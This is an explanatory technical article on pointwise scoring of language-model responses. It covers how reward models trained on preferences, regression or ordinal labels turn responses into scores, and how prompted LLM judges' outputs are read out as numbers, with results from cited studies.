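# Pointwise evaluation: scoring each model response on its own

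## What it means to score one response at a time

In pointwise evaluation, a judge reads a prompt and one response from a language model, then scores the response for quality. The judge may be a person, a language model prompted with grading instructions, or a reward model, which is a network trained to produce a score from a prompt and a response. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several responses, to reward a model during training, and to compare models. The main alternative is to show the judge two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better.

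As a function, a pointwise score is

s = J(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the response and s is a real number. The grading instructions, the scale and the judge's own weights are all part of J, and they stay the same from one response to the next. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, a framework for mapping what language models can and cannot do, write the grading prompt p out separately, as J(y | x, p) → s, which comes to the same thing. The prompts themselves vary a good deal. A sample in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for step-by-step reasoning and then an integer from 1 to 10, while the one in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asks for a bare integer from 0 to 100 and rules out any explanation.

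In pairwise comparison, the judge gets x and two responses and returns the better one, or a tie if the instructions allow it. In listwise judging, it gets three or more responses and returns a ranking or a score for each. A pointwise judge can replace either. *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that, for reward models, comparing two scores gives a preference and sorting many gives a ranking. A judge that can only pick winners cannot replace a pointwise judge, because it has nothing to return when there is a single response.

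### Where the names come from

The terms pointwise, pairwise and listwise come from learning to rank, the branch of information retrieval that trains models to order documents for a search query. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, called methods that learn from pairs of documents the "pairwise approach" and proposed a "listwise approach" that learns from whole lists. Liu (2009) sorted the field into pointwise, pairwise and listwise approaches according to the learning algorithm's input, what it has to predict, which functions it can choose among and which loss it minimises. The terms therefore first described ways of training. After training, most of these methods produced a function that scores one document by itself, and Liu remarked that this function is "a kind of 'pointwise' function" in all three approaches. People who write about language-model judges have since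 applied the terms to judging instead of training, which causes some of the confusion described below.

Psychologists faced the same choice long before. On the rating scale named after Rensis Likert, a respondent rates one item at a time by choosing from an ordered set of answers. In L. L. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), a single observer instead compares stimuli two at a time and may not answer "equal". Thurstone's law derives the distance between two stimuli on a scale from the proportion of times the observer puts one above the other. This method turns comparisons into a value for each item, as does the training of most reward models.

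### A test for the format

The clearest criterion also comes from search ranking. *Learning Groupwise Multivariate Scoring Functions Using Deep Neural Networks* (Ai, Wang and colleagues, 2018) separates univariate scoring functions from multivariate ones. A univariate function gives a document the same score even if any or all of the other documents change. Applied to model responses, this means **the score of response y must not change when the other candidates change**. Prompted judges often sample their text, so the same input may get a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. For these judges, the test applies to the distribution of scores, because a difference between two single runs doesn't show that the other candidates affected the score.

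Ai and colleagues described this property because they wanted to remove it. Suppose someone searches for a musician's name. If most of the retrieved pages are recent, the user probably wants news or tour dates, and if most are old, a biography or discography. The right score for each page then depends on the other pages, which a univariate function can't take into account. Their scorer read documents in groups and ranked them better on the logs of a commercial email search engine and on a public benchmark. Scoring model responses one at a time could lose information in the same way. If seven of eight answers to an arithmetic problem agree, a judge that sees all eight has reason to doubt the odd one out. Without the other answers, it would have to work out the sum.

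Some set-ups look pointwise or pairwise at first glance and turn out otherwise, so it is worth running the test on them.

Sources differ on whether scoring a response against a reference answer counts as pointwise evaluation. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how well language models grade students' solutions to mathematics problems, classifies its task as pointwise even though the judge compares each solution with a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists reference-guided scoring as a third format beside pointwise and pairwise. The first classification is right by the independence test, because the reference belongs to the problem and one student's mark does not change when another student submits a different solution.

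To get some of the benefit of comparison without its drawbacks, Wang and colleagues have several auxiliary models answer the prompt, and the judge compares those answers to extract a list of weighted criteria. It then scores each new response against the criteria, while also seeing a fixed baseline answer and the evaluation of that answer. With DeepSeek-R1 as judge, accuracy was 0.569 for plain pointwise scoring, 0.647 with the criteria, and 0.696 with both the criteria and the baseline. Although the judge sees another response each time, the method is still pointwise as long as the auxiliary answers and the baseline stay fixed, because replacing one of the models under evaluation doesn't change the other models' scores. It would not be pointwise if the criteria came from the candidates' own responses, since replacing one candidate could then change the criteria and therefore every score.

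**A rubric.** A list of criteria written in advance is part of J and causes no difficulty, but a rubric that changes can make a response's score depend on other responses. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward system that revises itself while a language model trains on it. Each rubric component reads one response at a time, but every five training steps a separate designer model looks over recent responses and may change the criteria or how they turn into points. Scores are independent of one another only between revisions, since a revision may change a response's score because of a flaw that other responses exposed. Comparisons should therefore use scores from the same stage.

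**Worked examples.** A judge can be given scored examples that show what a 3 or an 8 looks like. Like a rubric, these are compatible with pointwise scoring if they are the same for every response, but they don't make a judge pointwise. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) separately added a reference answer, a rubric and three to seven labelled examples to a judge that compares two responses, and the judge remained pairwise each time.

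The label "pointwise" is most often misapplied when a judge sees several responses in one call. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) describes a method in which language models grade one another's answers, and it calls each answer's grade a "point-wise score". In the variant that corrects for bias, the judge reads the shuffled answers in overlapping groups of three, then reads each group again in reverse order. Every answer appears in three groups and two orders, so the method averages six scores for each. Averaging evens out the effect of position but can't remove the influence of the other answers, because every score came from a prompt that contained two of them. The batch prompt in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) is more clearly not pointwise, because it forbids the judge to give two responses the same score, so a response can't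 receive a 4 if another already has it.

### Input, output and training data

The word "pointwise" can describe what the judge sees, what it outputs or what data it learned from, and a judge can be pointwise in one of these respects but not another. For example, the pairwise prompt in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* has the judge give two scores, such as a 3 and a 5. Someone who saw only those scores could not tell that the judge had read both responses together.

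DeepSeek-GRM is the best test case, because the people who built it call it pointwise and mean something else by the word. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, present it as a generative reward model, one that writes its judgment out as text. Given a query and any number of responses, it first writes principles suited to the case, then a critique, and the critique contains a score from 1 to 10 for each response. In symbols,

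{S₁, …, Sₙ} = f(C), where the model generates the critique C from (x, y₁, …, yₙ)

and f simply extracts the numbers. Liu and colleagues define "pointwise" by the output: every response gets its own score, where a pairwise model would name a winner. But C depends on all the responses, and so do the principles behind it. Nothing in the formula stops S₁ from changing when y₂ does. Only with n = 1 does it reduce to J(x, y).

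The training rule doesn't require the judge to score each response independently either. During reinforcement learning, the judge gets a reward of +1 if it gives the best response in a group the strictly highest score, and −1 otherwise. Scoring the best response 9 and the other 8 therefore gets the same reward as scoring them 4 and 2. The score has to match a label only when the judge is given a single response.

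Liu and colleagues tested whether the form of the input matters. They used the part of RMB, a reward-model benchmark, in which each query comes with several responses and the judge has to find the best. With pair input, the judge saw the best response alongside each of the others in turn, and an item counted as correct only if the best response won every time. With list input, it saw all the responses in one prompt. Accuracy on helpfulness was 62.1% with pairs and 62.3% with lists, and on harmlessness 57.5% and 57.0%. They conclude that performance is not sensitive to the input type. That is fair for accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a response's score is independent of the other responses in the prompt. The judge always saw at least one other response, and the accuracy figures record only whether the best response won. A response could get an 8 in a pair and a 5 in the list without changing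 either percentage. A direct check would hold one response fixed, change the others shown with it and record its score each time. The method also shuffles the responses before it samples repeated judgments, to avoid position effects, a precaution that isn't needed when the judge reads only one response.

The same model can also work as a strictly pointwise judge. On ReaLMistake, a benchmark for spotting errors in single responses, it scored 72.2 on a measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation of sound responses from faulty ones. A conventional reward model built on the same 27-billion-parameter base scored 69.3, and the instruction-tuned version of that base scored 65.8.

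The table compares these arrangements. It includes PairRM, a model that reads two responses and returns one number whose sign shows which one wins, so a judge that outputs a single number is not necessarily pointwise.

| Judge | Reads at once | Returns | Training data | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | one response | one score | pairs of responses | yes |
| Language model with a 1–10 prompt | one response | one score | no grading data required | yes |
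| PairRM | two responses | one signed number | pairs of responses | no |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one response | one response | one score | single, paired and multiple responses | yes |
| DeepSeek-GRM, several responses | the whole set | one score each | single, paired and multiple responses | not guaranteed |

The Bradley-Terry model in the first row treats the probability that one response beats another as a function of the difference between their scores, so a scorer trained on comparisons can still score one response at a time. From here on, "pointwise" means that the judge is given one response at a time.

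### What follows from the definition

Some properties of pointwise scoring need no experiment, because they follow from s = J(x, y).

Pointwise scoring implies a ranking without cycles. If y₁ scores above y₂ and y₂ above y₃, then y₁ scores above y₃. Equal scores leave a pair unordered but don't create a cycle. A pairwise judge makes three separate decisions about three responses, and it can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Turning those verdicts into a ranking then requires a vote or a tournament, as *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes. The guarantee for pointwise scoring assumes that each response keeps a single score. If a noisy judge rescores the responses for every comparison, cycles can return. The absence of cycles is also weak evidence that the scores reflect quality, since scoring responses by word count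 would avoid cycles too.

Pointwise scoring also avoids position bias between candidates, because the judge sees only one response at a time. The size of this benefit depends on the pairwise judge one would otherwise use. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses shown to Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, its verdict stayed the same in an average of 83.4% of cases, or 91.3% when it reasoned explicitly before the verdict. *JudgeStealer* identifies prompt wording and random decoding as other sources of instability in prompted judges, and scoring responses separately doesn't reduce either.

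Finally, the number of judge calls in pointwise scoring grows in proportion to the number of responses. Scoring n responses to one prompt takes n calls, while comparing every pair once takes n(n − 1)/2, and comparing every pair in both orders, to cancel position bias, takes n(n − 1). For eight responses, that is 8 calls for pointwise scoring, 28 for comparing each pair once, and 56 for comparing each pair in both orders. Each pairwise call contains two responses, so the judge reads 8 responses in pointwise scoring, compared with 56 or 112 in pairwise comparison.

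Wang and colleagues rejected pairwise evaluation because it required too many calls to be practical at the scale of their benchmark. They evaluated 21 models on 3,343 queries. Scoring each response with one call takes about 70,000 calls, while comparing every pair in one order takes roughly 702,000. Adding a twenty-second model would require 3,343 more pointwise calls, or 21 times as many pairwise ones. The existing pointwise scores would remain usable because they don't depend on which other models are evaluated.

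Comparing every pair of responses takes a number of calls that grows quadratically with the number of responses, but other comparison methods need fewer. A knockout tournament among eight responses finds a winner in seven calls, one fewer than pointwise scoring needs, though it leaves most of the responses unranked. Comparing each response with one fixed baseline takes one call per response. A listwise judge can compare all eight in a single call if they fit in its input.

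## Scores from trained reward models

Most trained reward models score one response at a time, even though they learned from pairs. To build one, developers usually start from a language model that can already follow instructions. As such a model reads a text, it computes a long list of numbers at each token (a word or piece of a word). This list is called the hidden state, and the model normally uses it to predict the next token. A reward model uses it to produce a score instead. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes the standard construction:

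1. Join the prompt x and the response y into one text and run the network over it once.
2. Take the hidden state h(x, y) at the last token, by which point the network has read everything.
3. Pass it through a scalar head, a small layer that returns a single number: r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b.

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, and b is a constant. The network generates no text, so scoring takes little compute. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), it takes as much as generating one token. Before training, the weights in the new head are arbitrary, so the score is meaningless.

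Reward models are usually trained on prompts that each have two responses and a label showing which one an annotator preferred. The network scores each response separately, using the same weights, and the two scores are combined only in the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

### From preferences to a loss

The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that i beats j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Writing each strength as p = eʳ lets the score r take any value, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by the first term then gives

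P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = e^r(x,y₁) / (e^r(x,y₁) + e^r(x,y₂)) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

Training looks for the weights that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. For a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, this means minimising

L = −log sigmoid(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

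averaged over all pairs. If the preferred response leads by 1.4, the loss is 0.22. If the scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the preferred response trails by 1.4 it is 1.62. The loss pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down with equal force, and the force is one minus the predicted probability. A pair that the model gets right by 1.4 therefore exerts a force of 0.2, and one that it gets wrong by 1.4 exerts a force of 0.8.

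*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions this formula requires about annotators. Each response has a fixed value for its prompt, each annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. If the difference is normally distributed instead, the result is Thurstone's model.

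Reward models are trained on very little data per response. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous models, had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. That is an average of more than 26,000 per model, enough to estimate one score for each. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, which is too little to estimate a separate score for every response. A neural network can still score responses because it does so from their features, so training on one comparison also changes the scores of similar responses. This is also why the model can score a response that no annotator has seen.

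### What the loss leaves open

Suppose that we add a constant c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, and choose a different constant for each prompt. The loss contains only the difference

[r(x, y₊) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₋) + c(x)] = r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)

so it doesn't change. **The training data fix the differences between responses to the same prompt and leave the level of each prompt's scores open.**

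For example, suppose two responses to prompt A get rewards of 2.0 and 0.6. The difference is 1.4, so the model predicts that an annotator would prefer the first response with a probability of about 0.80. Two responses to prompt B get 4.1 and 3.9, which gives a probability of about 0.55. These scores don't show that the weaker response to B, at 3.9, is better than the stronger response to A, at 2.0. If we subtract 3 from both scores on B, they become 1.1 and 0.9, which are both below 2.0, but the probability is still 0.55 and the loss on every training pair is the same. Putting 3.9 − 2.0 into the sigmoid gives 0.87, but this would be a prediction about responses to different prompts, which the training data never compared.

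*ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning how strong preferences are, recalls a classical result about Bradley-Terry scores. The scores have one free constant if the comparisons connect all the items, directly or through other items (strictly, there must be a chain of wins from any item to any other). If a dataset compares poems with poems and code with code but never poems with code, the scores give no grounds for comparing a poem with a piece of code. Ordinary preference data is a more extreme case, since each response is compared only with other responses to the same prompt.

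For the same reason, a single score isn't the probability that a response is good, although Lambert writes at one point that reward models output the probability that a text is "of high quality", meaning the chosen one in a pair. The sigmoid of 2.0, for example, is 0.88, which is the predicted chance that a response scoring 2.0 beats one scoring 0 on the same prompt. The loss doesn't determine how good a response scoring 0 would be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that a single Bradley-Terry reward has no intrinsic meaning as a probability.

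The offset doesn't affect best-of-n selection, because all the candidates answer the same prompt. It also cancels in training methods that subtract the average reward of a prompt's group of samples. It does matter when someone averages raw rewards over different sets of prompts or keeps every response above some threshold.

In practice, the offset c(x) can't vary freely from prompt to prompt, because the same weights produce every score. A network that has learned to give lower scores to history answers with factual errors will probably do the same for chemistry answers. The offsets are therefore unlikely to vary widely, and comparing scores between prompts may provide some information.

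But it doesn't give the offsets a meaning, as the formula for the head shows. Let m be the average of the two hidden states for a prompt, so that the preferred response has the hidden state m + d and the rejected one m − d. Their scores are w · m + b + w · d and w · m + b − w · d. The loss depends only on w · d, so training selects weights that separate the responses. The offset is w · m + b, the score those weights happen to give the average hidden state. The starting weights and the length of training can both affect it, and a second run could fit the preferences equally well with different offsets. The clearest example is the constant b, which cancels in every pair, so the preference data never move it from its starting value.

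### Models trained on absolute labels

A loss that compares each score with its own label doesn't have this freedom, so the score's meaning depends on the label.

**Regression on ratings.** Annotators for HelpSteer2, the dataset that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues extended, rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A regression reward model has the same architecture as before, with one output per attribute or a single output for helpfulness, and training minimises the squared difference between the output and the rating. Adding 1 to every score of a perfect model would raise its loss from 0 to 1, so training now fixes the offset of the scores. The helpfulness score estimates the average rating that these annotators would give under these guidelines, where 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. Developers filtering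 training data can therefore keep every response that scores above 3, whereas a Bradley-Terry model only lets them keep the best of several responses to the same prompt.

Annotators saw both responses to a prompt before rating either, so their ratings were not pointwise, even though the reward model trained on them scores each response on its own. Equal ratings also didn't always mean that annotators had no preference. They consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

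**Correct or incorrect.** For mathematics and code, where a checker can verify the final answer, developers can train a classifier on solutions labelled 1 or 0. Lambert calls this kind of classifier an outcome reward model and notes that the term has had several meanings. In the version he adopts, the head returns a number at every token of the solution, the sigmoid turns it into a probability, and training pushes every probability towards the label of the whole solution. Each probability then estimates the chance that the solution ends in the right answer. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is still labelled 1.

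The token probabilities must be combined to get one score per response, and Lambert lists the mean, the minimum and the product among the options. The choice can change what the score means. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the mean is 0.99 and the product is about 0.13. Lambert also warns that training on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution with the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't produce an outcome reward model. Although the labels come from a checker, the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged.

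Sun and colleagues propose a different classifier, trained on ordinary preference data. They split each pair, label the preferred response 1 and the other 0, and train the classifier on the responses one by one. Its output before the sigmoid serves as the reward. The corresponding probability is relative, because it is the chance that the response beats a randomly drawn opponent. If the opponents always answer the same prompt, every prompt has one win and one loss per pair, so the average probability on each prompt should be 0.5 however good or bad its responses are. The training loss does fix the offset, but at a level that removes any difference in quality between prompts, so a mediocre answer gets a high score if its rivals are terrible.

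**Ordinal models.** A score of 2.5 from a regression model may mean that annotators would waver between 2 and 3, or that half would say 1 and half 4. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that separates these cases by assigning a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. The model has no scalar head and instead uses the language model's next-token probabilities for the digits "1" to "9", rescaled to add up to one. The reward is the average rating, weighted by probability.

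The training pairs enter through the chance that a rating drawn for the preferred response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response:

P(y₊ preferred to y₋ | x) = Σₛ P(S₊ = s) · P(S₋ < s)

The bounded scale makes the scores easier to read, but training on pairs alone doesn't determine how high they should be. The formula gives 1 whether the model is certain that the preferred response is a 5 and the other a 3, or certain that they are an 8 and a 6. The developers therefore add a label of good, normal or bad to the responses and train the model to put its probability on 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. A score of 8 then means that a response belongs among those the labellers called good.

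Because any rating from 7 to 9 is higher than any rating from 1 to 3, a strict version of this rule gives a pair of one good and one bad response the same loss whether the good one gets a 7 or a 9. The final method, region flooding tuning, widens the set of rating combinations that count, so that a larger gap lowers the loss again. Leaving this step out reduced performance by 1.0% to 2.9% on one benchmark.

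Label quality also limits how well this works. For general data, an AI system assigned coarse labels, and people made simple corrections. Adding these labels to the 32-billion-parameter model's training data raised its accuracy on tasks with checkable answers from 66.1% to 67.3%, but lowered it on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, from 91.3% to 88.9%. The developers suspect that noise in the labels caused the drop.

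### Comparisons of the training objectives

*HelpSteer2-Preference* has the best-matched comparison, because the same annotators rated the responses and chose between them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues could therefore train both kinds of model on the same prompts and responses, using human labels collected for each purpose. They kept 7,118 preference pairs after discarding those on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, and trained every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They then tested the models on the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench, where a pair counts as correct if the better response gets the higher score.

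Annotators also rated the preferred response as slightly better, better or much better, and these ratings give a preference strength m of 1, 2 or 3. One variant of the Bradley-Terry loss uses m as the margin by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's. Another, called scaled, multiplies the ordinary loss by m, so that stronger preferences count for more.

| Training objective | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
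|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, starting from the helpfulness regression | 93.7 |

The best regression model scores 0.3 points higher than the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels, including the strength of preference. That seems right for a model of this size. Combining the two did better than either alone, probably because ratings and preferences contain partly different information.

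The combined model also shows how a score can lose its meaning. It began as a regression model whose outputs lay roughly between 0 and 4, with 3 meaning "mostly helpful". Bradley-Terry training and a further step that exaggerated the change in its weights made it better at ordering responses, bringing its accuracy to 94.1%. But its rewards on RewardBench then ranged from −33.50 to 2.654, so they could no longer be read on the original scale.

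With smaller models, regression seems to have a large advantage over Bradley-Terry. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters on the HelpSteer2 data, using each method separately. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of the 40, often by more than ten points. Gemma 2 9B, for example, reached 88.1% with regression and 72.3% with Bradley-Terry.

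These gaps may not come from the objectives themselves, because the two kinds of model were trained differently. The regression models trained for two epochs (passes through the data) and the Bradley-Terry models for one. The regression models also learned from five ratings per response, and the researchers searched for the weighting of the five outputs that best predicted preferences on a validation set. Several Bradley-Terry models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, such as Mistral 7B v0.3 at 54.5%, which looks more like failed training than a limit of the method. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry, and note that the two methods perform alike at 70 billion parameters. In practice, regression is easier to get right with a small model and a small dataset.

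The ordinal loss has a modest advantage over the Bradley-Terry loss. When its developers replaced it with Bradley-Terry on the same 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 1.1% to 2.1% across benchmarks. In a separate role-play test, with all models trained only on role-play data, plain Bradley-Terry averaged 63.5%. Adding a margin raised that to 64.2%, nearly matching the ordinal model's 64.3%. With the good, normal and bad labels, the ordinal model rose to 65.4%.

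Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry with their won-or-lost classifier in simulations where an existing reward model supplied the labels, with errors at a controlled rate. They judged each trained model by having it pick the best of 500 responses. The classifier generally did better, and its performance fell less as errors became more common, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The trained models were small and used fixed numerical summaries of the text as input, so the result may not carry over to fully trained language models.

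All these tests use only the order of responses to the same prompt, so a model could have meaningless offsets between prompts and still get a perfect result on any of them.

### Collecting comparisons across prompts

Sun and colleagues also question comparing only responses to the same prompt. They propose showing an annotator two different prompts, each with one response, and asking which response is better for its own prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss works as before, with r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂) as the difference in reward.

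Their main argument is about the quality of the labels. Suppose that an annotator labels a pair correctly with probability sigmoid(β|Δ|), where Δ is the true difference in value and β the annotator's skill. At β = 0 the annotator is guessing. Two responses that the same model gives to the same prompt are often about equally good, so Δ is small and many labels are wrong. If the values of responses to a prompt follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance v, then by their calculation 67.5% of labels are correct when β²v = 1, 72.5% when it is 2, and 84.3% when it is 10. (These percentages fit a Δ with variance v. Two independent draws differ with variance 2v, which would put the first figure at 72.5%, but the argument doesn't depend on this.)

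When the two responses come from different prompts, Δ also includes the difference between the prompts' average values. If those averages vary as much as responses to a single prompt do, the variance of Δ doubles, which on Sun and colleagues' figures raises the expected share of correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5%. They prove more generally that, for any symmetric distribution with a single peak and any accuracy curve that rises with |Δ| at a diminishing rate, comparing across prompts gives at least as many correct labels on average.

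The proof's weakest assumption is that β stays the same. Judging whether a sonnet answers its prompt better than a proof answers its own may be much harder than choosing between two answers to a tax question. In the example where the variance doubles, a fall of about 29% in β would cancel the whole gain. The experiments can't settle whether β falls, because the annotator was a reward model, which can compare any two scores equally easily.

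Within that limit, the simulation results support the proposal. With 40,000 comparisons, training on cross-prompt data led to better best-of-500 selections than training on same-prompt data across six language models and two datasets. The advantage shrank when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst. It was greatest when they paired the two middle-ranked responses, and same-prompt training on those pairs often failed to produce a useful model. Randomly chosen pairs had value differences close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so this problem is probably common in practice.

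Cross-prompt comparisons would also address the offset, although the experiments didn't measure this. Adding c(x₁) and c(x₂) to the two scores changes their difference unless the constants are equal. If comparisons link all the prompts, directly or through other prompts, the only remaining freedom is a single constant added to every score. The claim that the 3.9 response on prompt B beats the 2.0 response on prompt A then becomes a prediction that one can check against an annotator's choice. Pairing poems only with other poems would leave the level of poems relative to code undetermined.

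Because of the remaining constant, a score of 0 or 3 still corresponds to no particular level of quality, so setting a threshold for "good enough" would also require some absolute labels. The offsets would also depend on what the annotators meant by "better". If they tend to favour answers to interesting or difficult prompts, the model will learn to give those prompts higher scores. Similarly, if the simulated annotator had learned only from same-prompt pairs, its choices between prompts would reflect its own arbitrary offsets, and the new model would learn them.

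## Scores from prompted language-model judges

A language model prompted to grade responses needs no preference data, and a developer can change what it grades by editing the prompt. Its raw output is a probability for every token that could come next, so the developer has to choose how to turn those probabilities into a score. This choice can change accuracy by several percentage points.

### From prompt to number

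Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, use a fairly typical prompt. Scoring a response with it goes like this:

1. The instruction tells the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail and ethicality.
2. The scale limits the answer to an integer from 1 to 9.
3. A rubric, which this prompt leaves out, would describe what earns each score or list the points that a good response contains.
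4. The judge reads the user's prompt and the response. In one version of the instructions it then writes a short explanation, and in the other it goes straight to the score.
5. The read-out turns the judge's output into the final number.

Sometimes the judge's output contains no usable score. Wang, Zhang and Choi then record a 1, the lowest score, so a formatting mistake by the judge counts against the response.

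*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) has the judge write part of its own prompt. For grading the coherence of news summaries, the judge receives a definition of coherence and a scale from 1 to 5, then writes a list of evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's main points and checking that the summary presents them in a logical order. The prompt for every summary includes those steps and ends with a form in which the judge fills in the score. The paper calls the steps a chain of thought, a term that usually means reasoning about the case at hand, but the judge writes them before it has seen any summary, so they work like a fixed rubric.

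### The main read-outs

Suppose that a judge reads two responses separately and gives these probabilities to the possible scores:

| Response | P(7) | P(8) | P(9) | Written digit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 8 | 7.9 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 8 | 8.3 |

The simplest score is the digit the judge writes. If the judge always writes the most probable digit (the mode), both responses get an 8, even though a 9 is much more probable for B. Many systems instead sample the digit from the judge's probabilities. With one sample per response, B scores higher 43.5% of the time, A scores higher 10% of the time, and they tie otherwise.

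Averaging repeated samples recovers more of the distribution. With 20 samples per response, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.17. The true difference is 0.4, so B gets the higher average about 99% of the time, but the judge has to produce 20 scores for each response.

The expected value gets the same information from a single call. As in the ordinal reward model, each score k counts in proportion to its probability:

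s = Σₖ k · P(k)

For response A this is 7 × 0.20 + 8 × 0.70 + 9 × 0.10 = 7.9. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of fine-tuned models that give harmful answers, applies the same method to alignment scores from 0 to 100. If the judge, GPT-4o, puts 60% of its probability on 30 and 40% on 40, the response scores 34.

Liu, Iter and colleagues introduced this probability-weighted score for text evaluation because one digit often dominated the judge's scores and models tended to write whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time, so they estimated them from 20 samples. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, weighting raised the Spearman rank correlation with people from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5. Their evidence for weighting is weak for GPT-4, whose Spearman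 correlation rose only from 0.502 to 0.514 and whose Kendall correlation, another rank measure, was lower with weighting (0.418) than with whole numbers (0.446). Liu, Iter and colleagues attribute the Kendall result to ties, which they say inflate the figure for whole-number scores.

A judge can also answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the response is good, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes the score. This score measures how likely the judge is to call the response good, not how good it is, so two good answers might get 0.98 and 0.99 even if one is clearly better.

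The last common read-out adds up rubric items:

s = Σᵢ wᵢ · cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the response satisfies item i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the number of points for that item. If a rubric for a medical answer gives 3 points for the right diagnosis, 2 for naming the test that confirms it and 1 for clarity, a response that misses only the test gets 4 out of 6. The sum shows where points went, but it also lets strengths make up for failures. A clear answer that names the right test and the wrong diagnosis still gets half marks.

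### The expected value against the written digit

Wang, Zhang and Choi compare the first and third of these read-outs, the written digit and the expected value, most fully. They used GPT-4o and three small open models as judges, including Prometheus 2, which was trained specifically to grade. They tested the judges on RewardBench and on pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions, keeping only the 1,132 pairs on which all the human voters agreed. A judge got one point for scoring the better response higher and half a point for a tie. The expected value beat the most probable digit in 92 of 120 comparisons, some of which used judges that saw both responses at once.

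These are the pointwise results on RewardBench, in percent:

| Judge | Digit, after reasoning | Digit, no reasoning | Expected value, after reasoning | Expected value, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Ties explain most of the expected value's advantage, because it preserves small differences between responses that get the same digit. Without reasoning, GPT-4o gave both responses the same digit in 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the expected value favoured the better response 72% of the time. Since a tie counts as half a point, breaking those ties should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points. The actual gain was 4.0. For Llama, which tied on 35% of pairs, the same calculation gives 6.7 points,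 compared with an actual gain of 7.1. When the digits differed, they were about as accurate as the expected values.

Some other ways of using the distribution did about as well. Subtracting a penalty for the chance of a low score raised GPT-4o from 88.0% to 88.4% and Llama from 79.3% to 79.9%. Another method compares two responses by how often a score drawn for one would exceed a score drawn for the other. It reached 87.8% with GPT-4o and 78.9% with Llama.

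That second method can produce a cycle of preferences, which pointwise scoring normally rules out. The judge still reads each response alone, but the method compares two whole distributions instead of two numbers. For example, suppose three responses have their probability spread evenly over the scores {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}, so each has an expected score of 5. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine possible pairs of scores.

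### Why written reasoning can lower accuracy

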